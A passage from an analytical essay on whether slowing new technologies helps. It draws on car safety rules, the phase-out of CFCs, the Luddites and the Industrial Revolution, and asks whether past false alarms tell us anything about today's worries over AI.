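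The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the standards in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new equipment. To test this, Peltzman built a statistical model of death rates before regulation, using factors such as income, drinking, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used it to predict death rates after regulation. The actual rates were no lower than predicted.

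Peltzman's explanation was that drivers who feel safer will drive faster or less carefully, because a crash is less dangerous to them. National figures over time fitted this idea, with fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, but his comparisons between states did not show the same pattern. He also argued that people would have bought safer cars anyway as they grew richer, so the law required some equipment they would have chosen themselves.

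Other researchers replied that the prediction depended heavily on what went into the model. Leon Robertson's 1981 article *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* compared vehicles that had to meet the standards with vehicles that did not. He estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, and found no sign that the regulated cars killed more pedestrians. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham extended Peltzman's kind of analysis to later years. They found some of the careless driving that Peltzman had predicted, but it cancelled only part of the benefit.

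Robertson's method is more direct, although people who buy newer cars may also be more careful drivers. Peltzman was writing when many cars on the road still predated the rules. Given the later evidence, the standards probably saved many lives, though fewer than engineers would expect from crash tests. It is harder to say how many of those lives to credit to critics. Volvo had introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 without an American law requiring it, and other manufacturers might have followed eventually.

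Car use kept growing, with Americans driving about twice as many miles in 1987 as in 1966. The standards applied only to new cars, so their benefit grew as owners replaced old ones. Slower car sales would have delayed that benefit.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

From 1928, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) served as safer replacements for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* shows that output of the two most common CFCs rose from 544 tonnes in 1931 to about 400,000 tonnes in 1967.

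In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could drift to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The first response was quick. World production of CFC-11, a gas common in spray cans, fell by 15% in 1975, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Production and release data*, though a recession probably contributed. The United States passed a ban on CFC aerosols in 1977, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries acted around the same time. Companies such as DuPont, worried about their image, took CFCs out of their sprays.

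Replacing CFCs in aerosols was the easy part, because a pump-action spray cost no more. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to freeze the other uses of CFCs in 1980, but industry blocked it. Manufacturers had begun research on substitutes for refrigeration but dropped it around 1981, because the substitutes would cost two to five times as much and regulation seemed unlikely. Meanwhile, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams used more and more CFCs. Aerosols had accounted for about half of all use in 1974. By 1988, aerosols and minor uses together made up only 5%, but total emissions peaked that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs)*.

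Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists did not firmly attribute the hole to CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty was signed. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade.

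Patenting of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals grew after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which is evidence against the common objection that the treaty succeeded only because industry already had cheap substitutes. Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. They then rose by about 400% relative to patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135% on a more cautious method. The rise was gradual and became clear only from 1989, whereas patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

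This is good evidence that industry had not solved the problem by 1987. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because scientists discovered the ozone hole at nearly the same time, and that discovery would itself have made companies expect regulation. Dugoua checked whether shoppers were responsible. Patents rose just as much for chemicals with no consumer uses, so the boycotts and worries that worked on spray cans don't explain the wider increase.

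*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without any regulation, in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the model, the world had lost 67% of its ozone by 2065, and sunburning radiation in northern mid-latitude summers had more than doubled by 2060. But governments would probably not have let this go on for 80 years without acting. Without Molina and Rowland, it is more likely that someone would have found the ozone hole in the 1980s and then needed years to work out the cause. Their warning probably led the world to act some years earlier, which reduced the damage.

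Recovery is slow because the chemicals last for decades. Cassella (2026) reports in *NASA Confirms* that chlorine from these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica and reports that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

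In 2022 the UN's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade by spacecraft debris and leaks from chemical factories that still use some ozone-depleting substances as raw materials.

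CFCs are the only one of the three technologies that governments slowed and then stopped. But they did so as the remedy, after critics had made their case, and people kept buying refrigerators. Between 1974 and 1987, critics needed a rule that would make research on substitutes worth paying for more than they needed time.

Before 1974 the pace mattered more. The damage depends on the total amount released, and production of CFC-11 more than doubled between 1967 and 1974. Slower growth would have meant less chlorine on its way to the stratosphere when the warning came. But nobody in those years had a reason to single out CFCs, so only a general slowdown of new chemicals would have limited them, and one that began in the 1920s would have kept poisonous and flammable refrigerants in people's kitchens for longer.

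## Would a slower Industrial Revolution have been better?

Both sides of the argument about pace cite the Industrial Revolution, which transformed the British economy between about 1760 and 1840. One side points to the workers it ruined and the other to the wealth of later generations. Boilers, cars and CFCs did harm through faults that engineers could correct while people went on using the technology. Textile machinery, however, harmed workers even when it worked as intended, because it let fewer people, or lower-paid ones, make the same cloth, and a weaver of 40 could not easily start again in another trade. In a case like this, a slower pace might help even if nobody improves the machine, because workers have longer to leave a declining trade and their children have time to avoid it.

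### Who were the Luddites?

English textile workers complained about machines long before the Luddites. *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786*, printed in the *Leeds Intelligencer* and *Leeds Mercury*, said that scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning, had put thousands of people out of work.

In 1811 stocking-knitters near Nottingham began smashing machines at night, and the attacks soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The attackers signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice who supposedly wrecked two knitting frames in 1779.

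Their demands varied by trade. The knitters worked on frames, a machine more than 200 years old. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, poor-quality goods and who replaced skilled workers to drive down wages. The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, wanted to be rid of the shearing frame, which did their job. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, Luddites also organised petitions and public protests and wrote to officials and industrialists. A letter to a Gloucestershire clothier in May 1812, reproduced in Randall's *Engines of Mischief*, threatened arson and demanded better pay for the people working his machines. So Luddites opposed particular machines or the terms on which employers used them, but few opposed machinery as such. Trade unions had been illegal since 1799, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm, quoted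 in Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, described this kind of protest as "collective bargaining by riot".

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, at a time when as many as a million people worked in textiles. The government nevertheless sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. Lord Byron, one of the few to object, told the House of Lords that only "absolute want" could have driven such people to riot. By about 1816 the authorities had crushed the movement.

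### Did workers share in the gains?

Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, lived in Manchester in the 1840s and described manufacturers growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen gave the name *Engels' pause* to the decades up to 1840, when British wages lagged behind output per worker. According to Allen (2009), output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose only 12%, and it did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage rose 123%.

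*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes parts of this account and lists rival estimates. The 12% figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark's estimate is much higher, mainly because he measures the cost of living differently, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's falls in between.

| Estimate | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
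| Output per worker (Crafts's correction) | 39% |
| Real wage (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wage (Feinstein's earnings, Allen's prices) | 18% |
| Real wage (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wage (Clark) | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause in wage growth to explain. Allen and Crafts both prefer the lower wage figures but disagree about who received the gains that workers did not.

In Allen's model, the early gains from industrialization went to the owners of capital. Factories, and the towns that grew up around them, needed heavy investment. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from profits and rents. When inventions spread faster after 1800, capital became scarce compared with what the new methods required, and its owners took a larger share of national income. They invested some of that income, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise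 along with output. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity from the start, because property owners would then have had too little to invest.

Crafts, using newer data, finds that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landowners. Workers' pay kept pace with the value of what the country produced, but it did not buy much more, because cotton cloth and other manufactures were falling in price compared with the things workers bought, such as food. Crafts thinks the main problem was that productivity grew so slowly, with output per worker only 16% higher in 1820 than in 1770. Slides published by the Bank of England, *How does technological progress impact work*, also call technical progress "regrettably slow in much of the economy".

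Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, come closest to testing a slower Industrial Revolution. They estimate that before 1760 the English population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing wages down, and that faster technical progress raised this limit to 1.5% after 1760. The population did grow that fast for a time, as people married younger and fewer died of epidemic diseases. When they simulated the same surge with the old limit, wages fell by 1840 to 12% of their 1780 level. They don't think this would have happened, since such poverty would have changed birth and death rates long before, but the result indicates the size of the threat. With the new technology and no population surge, wages in the model grew by 1.15% a year, instead of the actual 0.15%.

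Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the pause to population growth rather than to capital taking the gains. In Allen's own model, the pause disappears if the population stays constant. If productivity grows only at its pre-industrial rate, the model shows no economic growth.

So a general slowdown of technology would probably have left the average worker poorer. The main doubt is whether the population surge was an outside shock, as Crafts and Mills assume. If textile jobs allowed couples to marry younger, slower industrialisation would also have meant fewer people competing for work. Crafts and Mills also leave out any effect of population on invention. None of these models tests a modest slowdown in one trade.

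Wage figures also don't reflect where people had to live. The Bank of England slides show that life expectancy at birth rose between the 1810s and the 1860s in London, other large towns, small towns and the countryside. But the figure for England and Wales as a whole barely changed, from 41.1 to 41.2 years, because people were moving from the countryside, where they could expect to live well over 40 years, to large towns, where they could expect about 33. Allen notes that Britain built its cities cheaply. If towns had grown more slowly, their councils might have kept up with the need for sewers and clean water, but somebody would still have had to be willing to pay for them.

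### The handloom weavers

Some workers did far worse than the average. The spinning machines of the 1770s made yarn cheap and plentiful, and many people who had spun at home took up weaving instead. By the 1810s Britain had nearly 250,000 handloom weavers. The power loom followed, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that one loom could outproduce 10 to 20 hand weavers and that the new weaving factories created relatively few jobs. The average pay of handloom weavers in the cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820. Factory workers earned about 120, and their real pay hardly grew between 1806 and 1835.

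The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, conceding that machines could make workers redundant and leave them worse off.

Slower adoption of the power loom would have helped some handloom weavers, but the loom was only part of their problem. Their pay had already collapsed by 1820, when handlooms still outnumbered power looms by more than ten to one. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so the good wages of the early 1800s had drawn many people into the trade, and soldiers came home looking for work after the war with France ended in 1815. The weavers needed a way out of the trade as well as more time, since a slower changeover might have encouraged parents to put their children into work that had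 no future.

### How far did protest bring reform?

Workers eventually got better terms, though too late for most of the Luddites. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824 but imposed new restrictions a year later. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* dates the right to picket peacefully to 1859 and full legal recognition of unions to 1871, 60 years after the first Luddite attacks. The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester and other industrial towns seats in Parliament. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labour in textile mills and provided inspectors to enforce the limits. In the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, import duties that had kept bread expensive.

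Protest helped bring about these changes, but slowly and with support from richer allies. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 people who were demanding political reform in Manchester, and killed up to 18 of them. The government first responded to this massacre, known as Peterloo, with more repression. Parliament widened the vote only 13 years later, and mostly for middle-class men. Factory workers campaigned for shorter hours, but the 1833 Factory Act also owed much to evangelical Tories who were horrified by child labour. The Luddites contributed little directly. Like the steamboat and car safety laws, the Act changed how people could use a technology without stopping its growth.

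Machine-breakers once slowed a technology. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed the threshing machines that took away their winter work, and signed their threats "Captain Swing". The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but farmers became wary of the machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé, in their history of the riots, consider Swing the only machine-breaking movement that succeeded, because threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

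### Was the backlash bound to fail?

Transformer argues that the Luddites lost because there were many more winners than losers. Most people were not skilled textile workers, and they wanted cheaper cloth. The croppers who led the movement in Yorkshire had served seven-year apprenticeships and enjoyed some legal protection, so insecurity was new to them. Unskilled labourers were already used to hardships like those of the 1810s, and few of them joined in. The essay finds very few cases in which a group of workers blocked a new technology entirely in the long run.

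The Luddites had few allies because many people gained from cheaper goods, but the number of winners can't have decided the matter by itself, since most of them could not vote either. Parliament represented property owners, who would probably have protected their property from rioters whatever the public thought of cheap stockings. Blocking a technology permanently is also a strict test of success, since many Luddites wanted better pay or limits on particular machines, and the Swing rioters gained from a delay.

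Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that for centuries European rulers feared unrest more than they wanted growth, so they often sided with threatened workers and guilds against labour-saving machines. In 1589 Elizabeth I reportedly refused to grant a patent for the stocking frame because it would ruin hand-knitters. On Frey's account, Britain industrialised first partly because its government began to side with manufacturers instead, as it did against the Luddites. Merchants had gained political influence, and a country that refused the machines risked losing trade to its rivals.

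France offers some support for this. Crowds broke machines there too in 1789, and afterwards French officials and manufacturers had more reason than British ones to fear provoking riots. France mechanised more slowly, but it also had more expensive coal and more than 20 years of revolution and war, so fear of workers cannot fully explain the delay. In England, the stocking frame spread despite the queen's refusal, and by 1811 thousands of families depended on it. An effective ban would have deprived those families of their trade, though it might have spared some hand-knitters.

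Frey does not think the defeated workers were wrong about their own interests. Crafts reports that Frey sees the period as a warning for the age of AI, because he believes wages stagnated while profits surged. Frey argues that governments that give in to such workers may make later generations poorer. This risk is a reason to help the workers in some other way.

Parliament considered two other ways to help textile workers, neither of which would have banned machines. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers. In 1812 it passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. A minimum wage would have made hand-weaving more expensive, giving manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Cash support would have avoided this.

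A tax on what capitalists and landlords spent could have helped the weavers without reducing investment, even if investment depended on high profits, as Allen claims. In his model, capitalists saved only about a fifth of their profits, and landlords about a seventh of their rents. Parliament could raise money from the rich through the income tax, but it abolished that tax in 1816, while weavers' pay was collapsing.

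### The modern case for slowing automation

Economists have recently worked out when slowing a machine's spread would be worthwhile, even if nobody learns anything new about its harms in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, build a model in which workers who lose out to automation move slowly to new occupations, sometimes with a spell of unemployment on the way, and become 18% less productive when they switch. The model also assumes that these workers cannot borrow to get through the bad years, and that the government can tax automation but cannot give them enough money to make up for their inability to borrow.

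Under these conditions, firms automate too fast. A displaced worker's income drops and then partly recovers, so money is worth most to that worker early on. A firm deciding when to buy a robot weighs present costs against future profits at the market rate of interest, and ignores that it is cutting workers' pay when they most need the money. Slowing automation gives them more income in those years. Beraja and Zorzi show that this can make the economy more efficient, so it can be worthwhile even for a government that does not care about equality. The reason for the tax disappears once workers have moved.

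They then fitted a more detailed version of the model to the United States since 1980. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain as much as if they could spend 0.80% more throughout their lives. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%.

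That gain is small, and its size depends heavily on the model. In the working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, 20 times as much. Changing the published version's assumptions one at a time kept the gain between 0.19% and 0.29%, but in all those variants wages diverged at the speed they actually did after 1980. In other trials, the gain was larger when wages diverged faster. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) also suggests that speed matters. In its model, workers adjust reasonably well to gradual automation but poorly to a rapid spread of AI.

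Firms may also automate too much because each saves on its own wages, while other firms bear most of the sales lost when laid-off workers spend less. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), this hurts owners as well as workers, but a voluntary agreement to limit automation would not last, because each firm does better by automating whether or not the others do. The basic version of the model assumes that wages stay fixed and that owners spend none of their extra income on the industry's products. Both assumptions make the problem look worse.

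Beraja and Zorzi accept that direct support would be better than a tax on automation if a government could provide enough of it. Displaced workers would have an income while they moved, and everyone else would benefit from the machines sooner. They calculate that helping displaced workers as much as the tax does would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Most of that would be a transfer between Americans, so the country would not be $1.1 trillion poorer, but the taxes to pay for it would do some damage. The total is also far more than governments usually spend on displaced workers. In 2022 the US Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

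## Is it a fallacy to say that people worried before and it turned out fine?

"Luddite" now mostly means someone with a foolish fear of technology. People bring up the Luddites to argue that today's fears are probably mistaken, because earlier generations feared the novel, the bicycle and the telephone, and everyone now likes these things. If this argument is sound, societies have little reason to slow down for critics, because most critics will turn out to be wrong.

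The writer Louis Anslow founded Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about technophobia and moral panics. Its makers hope that looking back at old fears will calm new ones and help people debate technology without panicking or protecting incumbents. Writers on AI now often make the same argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times".

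The most defensible version of the argument is about how much weight to give a warning. Nobody can investigate every warning, so people have to judge some by the record of similar ones. If people have repeatedly panicked about harmless inventions, widespread worry about AI should count for less than it otherwise would. This doesn't establish that any particular technology is safe.

Many optimists go further. A podcast that shares the name Pessimists Archive asked in its first episode, "Why can't we trust our own history?" A 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times accepts that AI may widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, but argues that progress has always done so and that there is no reason to expect anything different this time.

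### What can a list of examples prove?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized the argument that past worries turned out fine in 2024, after reading a thread that compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. He parodied it as reasoning that because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish. Everyone already knew that worries can be mistaken, and one mistaken worry shows no more than that.

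A longer list helps only if it is a fair sample. Alexander imagines a Russian army and an opposing army that differ in 100 ways. Someone who wants Russia to win and looks for Russian advantages is bound to find at least one, so listeners learn almost nothing when this person reports that Russia has good tanks. They would learn slightly more from a neutral observer who had picked tanks at random. The novel, the bicycle and the telephone are also selected evidence, because people chose them knowing that they are now widely loved. People who collect moral panics have no reason to include tobacco or leaded petrol, where the worries were justified.

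Alexander lists those two among the dangers that people worried about too little, along with the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions that led to the First World War. He argues that anyone who uses old panics as a rule of thumb must first show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible in principle. That goes a little far, since researchers can at least count particular kinds of warning, such as those about chemicals, but he is right that whoever offers the rule has to supply the evidence.

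He also finds the same mistake on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell means this as a warning against calling superintelligent machines impossible, but scientists have also correctly called perpetual motion machines impossible.

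Some of these examples only make fun of the critic. Socrates objected to writing, and we know this only because his students wrote it down. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote a treatise in praise of scribes in 1492 and had it printed two years later. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* calls this kind of mockery the *tu quoque* ("you too") fallacy, which attacks a person's behaviour instead of the argument. The fact that Plato wrote down Socrates' objection doesn't refute the claim that writing weakens memory.

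### What if every technology causes alarm?

Teachers who think pupils are getting worse often hear that Plato complained about the young too (though the best-known quotation is fake). One reader of Astral Codex Ten explained why this reply has some force. If older people complain about the young in every century, whatever the young are like, their complaints are no evidence about them, and we should use measurements instead.

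Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this exact. You apply it by comparing how often you would see the evidence if a claim were true with how often you would see it if the claim were false.

Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 40 are dangerous and 60 are safe. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Before hearing anything about one of them, you should give it a 40% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the public becomes alarmed about 36 of the 40 dangerous technologies and 27 of the 60 safe ones. If you hear alarm about a technology, it must be one of those 63, and 36 of the 63 are dangerous. So the chance of danger has risen from 40% to 57%. As a formula:

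P(dangerous, given alarm) = P(alarm, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.57

The result depends on how much more often alarm greets the dangerous technologies than the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous technologies that cause alarm | Share of safe technologies that cause alarm | Chance of danger once you hear alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
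| 50% | 80% | 29% |

If every technology causes alarm, as the optimists' examples suggest, the chance of danger stays at 40%. The optimists are then right that other people's worry is no reason to become more worried, but it is no reason to become less worried either. Alarm would be evidence of safety only if safe technologies caused it more often than dangerous ones, as in the last row. This could happen if people fear conspicuous new things like the bicycle and overlook slow poisons like lead. But optimists can't argue this if they also claim that people panic about every technology.

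Real warnings also include claims that others can test. Molina and Rowland blamed CFCs for destroying ozone, much as people had blamed bicycles for various illnesses, but the two chemists also described a reaction that other chemists could test. It also matters who is worried. Few bicycle makers warned that bicycles might be a catastrophe, but Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the leading AI researchers, are worried about AI. Another of Alexander's readers thought the coffee comparison might suit worries from important people who know little about AI, but not the worries of these three.

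If people worry about every new technology, and their worry is therefore no evidence either way, any reassurance has to come from the base rate, the share of technologies that turned out well. That share depends on what people count as turning out well.

### Fine by whose standards?

In 2025 the blogger algon33 reviewed the usual examples of foolish fear and concluded that many of the critics had been right. Rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did meet in them to organise the overthrow of kings in England and France. Books did make people memorise less, and machines did put textile workers out of work. The 2019 Quillette essay *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* gives another example, the moralists who predicted that cars would make casual sex easier.

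On this account, our values have changed since, which is why we think these changes turned out fine. People from earlier centuries might find our lives poorer, since we seldom recite poetry or sing together, and children no longer roam alone. Likewise, few Americans now know that cars displaced pedestrians from the street in the 1920s.

The people who judge that a technology turned out fine have usually grown up with it. They may still be right, because a change in values can be an improvement. Algon33 thinks that books, looms and coffee houses were worth having and concedes that the critics got many details wrong. The critics also tended to be vague. Almost any large change will fit a prediction that coffee houses will "destroy society", so the prediction is easy to call correct afterwards. Critics can also predict the right outcome but blame the wrong cause. For example, France would probably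 have had a revolution without coffee.

These cases therefore show that some fears dismissed as foolish were reasonable, but not that critics are usually right. They also show that an outcome described as "fine" can include serious losses for some people. A cropper who lost his trade had good reason to want a say in how quickly the machines came, even if his great-grandchildren were glad of them.

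### Does the past cover new kinds of change?

The Quillette essay mainly objects that optimists use facts about one thing to predict another. Some compare worry about driverless cars with the horse-and-buggy industry's protests against the first cars. But a driverless car can collect a great deal of data about its passengers, and an enemy could attack it through its network connection. The success of the car a century ago is no guide to either problem. The essay borrows the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's principle that the less precedent there is for a practice working, the less reason there is to prefer it.

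Gaus (2018) explains more fully why experience is a better guide to small changes than to large ones. He writes about political institutions, but much of his reasoning also applies to machines. A hypothetical society has to organise four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each one to markets, officials or a vote, so there are 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) possible societies. If officials now provide the public goods and markets do everything else, people can estimate the effects of handing the officials' role to voters, because the new society would be much like their own. They can say very little about a society where markets provide public goods, officials hand out private goods, voters set incomes and markets allocate jobs.

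Even the small change could surprise them, because the parts affect each other. If markets have made a few people very rich, for example, those people may control a vote on public goods, making it less democratic than it sounds. Gaus describes this with a model from biology, in which a design has N parts and each part is influenced by K others. When K is zero, two designs that differ in a single part will perform about equally well, so experience with one is a good guide to the other. That experience is no guide at all when every part influences every other part.

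By this reasoning, a precedent is useful when the new technology resembles the old one and its effects don't depend on much else. A century of driving experience can help predict how a driverless car will skid on ice, but it is much less useful for predicting what the car's maker will do with passengers' data. But if nobody can tell how a very different society would work, critics can't be confident that it would be a disaster either.

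Quillette goes too far in concluding that "analogies to history are analogies to nothing at all". Its own evidence is historical, including the mortgage crisis of 2008, which surprised forecasters because the house prices in their data had never collapsed. American house prices had fallen sharply in the early 1930s, so the forecasters needed more history. The essay also argues that most new things are bad, because 95% of new consumer products fail. But a product that nobody buys rarely hurts anyone except its investors, and its failure doesn't suggest that the products people do buy are dangerous.

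The objection is more persuasive when critics say exactly what is new. In the summer of 2026, a group that included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen signed a letter, "We Must Act Now", arguing that AI could transform the economy on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution, and in much less time. *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a reply published by the free-market foundation FEE, begins by noting that people have feared new technology before. That is true, but past fears of the bicycle are not evidence about the scale or speed of the change the letter described.

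### Who gets the credit for the good record?

The writer L. M. Sacasas named a related habit after the Borg, the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. According to The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex A Primer* (2013), people have a "Borg complex" if they say or assume that resisting a technology is useless. The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex Case Files 2* (2013) adds another symptom, which is mentioning earlier worries only to dismiss present ones. Axbom later applied the list of symptoms to generative AI and summed up this one as "People were worried before too, and things turned out fine."

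Sacasas argues that successful technologies look inevitable only in hindsight, because people forget the choices made along the way and the predictions that failed. He does not claim that people with a Borg complex are always wrong, but in one of his examples, a technology executive predicted that within three years it would seem "barbaric" to look at the world through glasses that did not display information. Three years later, almost nobody's glasses displayed information. Quillette suggests that such predictions could fill an "Optimists' Archive".

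When people forget the choices, they also forget the critics who influenced them. This objection matters most to the question of pace, as a second example with invented numbers shows. Suppose again that 100 technologies all cause alarm. Sixty are sound, and 40 have a serious fault. Critics get 30 of the faults fixed.

| | With critics | Without critics |
|---|---|---|
| Sound from the start | 60 | 60 |
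| Faulty, but fixed after criticism | 30 | 0 |
| Faulty and never fixed | 10 | 40 |
| **Turned out well** | **90** | **60** |

Suppose people worried about 100 technologies. Sixty of the warnings were false alarms, 30 were correct and led to repairs, and the other 10 technologies turned out badly. An observer who looks back sees that 90 technologies turned out well and concludes that all 90 warnings were false alarms and that critics were unnecessary. The observer has counted the critics' 30 successes as mistakes. If the next generation ignores its critics as a result, 40 of its 100 technologies will turn out badly instead of 10.

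The total of 90 does not prove that the critics helped, either. It would be the same if only ten technologies had been faulty and critics had fixed none of them. Telling these cases apart requires studying how and why each technology changed, as historians have done for steamboats and cars. Critics may also have kept some sound inventions off the market, and anyone who looks only at technologies in use will miss those.

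Readers of Astral Codex Ten gave two real examples of warnings that people now remember as false alarms: the warnings about the ozone layer and the Y2K bug. Computers that stored years as two digits might have failed when 1999 became 2000, so companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But one reader recalled that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and was surprised that they suffered so little. Another suggested that these businesses were using standard software, which the suppliers had already fixed. If so, the repairs protected even people who had ignored the warnings, but if not, some of the warnings were exaggerated.

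The invented example also shows how a good record could mislead people about speed. Suppose technologies began to spread so fast that critics had time to get only 10 faults fixed instead of 30. Then 70 technologies would turn out well, but people who relied on the old record would still expect 90. The example doesn't show that critics today have too little time, only that good results at one speed are not by themselves evidence that things will go well at a higher speed.

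### When should a record of failed warnings count?

Optimists can object that their opponents also choose examples that suit them. A list of coffee houses, looms and leaded petrol includes only fears that came true, which is no better than listing only fears that did not. Optimists also argue that people are biased towards alarm, so it is reasonable to discount warnings somewhat even without counting how many past fears came true. Alexander replies that people may be just as biased towards ignoring problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Finding out which bias is stronger would require the same count.

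One of his readers defended the coffee argument as a rule about motives, saying that most threats do not come true if the person describing them gains from being believed. The rule is sensible when a lock salesman warns you about burglars. Griffith Review similarly suggests that critics ask themselves whether their worries about the world are really worries about their own pension fund. But optimists have interests too. Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously* advertises an interview with Anslow by comparing panic over AI with panic over coffee, chess and the Walkman, and the newsletter's motto is "Optimists Make Money". The rule therefore gives people a reason to discount both sides.

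A narrower version of the argument still holds. Repeated failures of one kind of prediction are a good reason to trust that kind less. Suppose that such predictions come either from a good method, which is right half the time, or from a bad one, which is right one time in 20, and that both seem equally likely at first. (These numbers are also invented.) A good method would fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, and a bad one about 86% of the time. After three failures, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the method is good falls from 50% to 13%, and the chance that the next prediction will come true falls from 27.5% to 11%.

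The argument that people worried before and it turned out fine works only if nobody prevented the predicted harm, since an averted disaster doesn't discredit the method that predicted it. The new prediction must also resemble the old ones. Anslow's comparison in Freethink comes closer to meeting this second condition than the comparison with coffee does. A US surgeon general once warned that games like *Pac-Man* could make children violent, and nobody ever proved it. Anslow suspects that officials are making the same mistake about social media. The products, officials and children are similar in both cases. But an unproven harm may still exist, and knowing whether a game makes children violent doesn't help much in predicting whether an app will keep them awake.

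The Washington Examiner's *AI is going to be wonderful* relies on another record, the many failed predictions that machines would cause mass unemployment. It sets aside the question of whether AI might exterminate us, which it admits is "quite an omission". The omission is serious, because failed predictions about jobs are not evidence about extinction. Failed predictions of doomsday are some evidence, but less than they appear to be. Nobody could look back on a correct one, so the record would contain only failures even if the danger had been considerable.

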